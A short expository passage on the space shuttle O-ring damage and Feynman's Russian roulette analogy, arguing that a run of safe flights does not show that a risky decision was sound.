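The first O-ring damage on the space shuttle appeared on the second flight. If NASA had grounded the fleet until it understood the cause, it would have delayed or lost some of the next 22 flights, all of which returned safely. Feynman compared this record to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The 22 safe returns don't show that grounding the fleet would have been needless, or that flying was a good decision, because such a run was likely even at the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of failure per flight.
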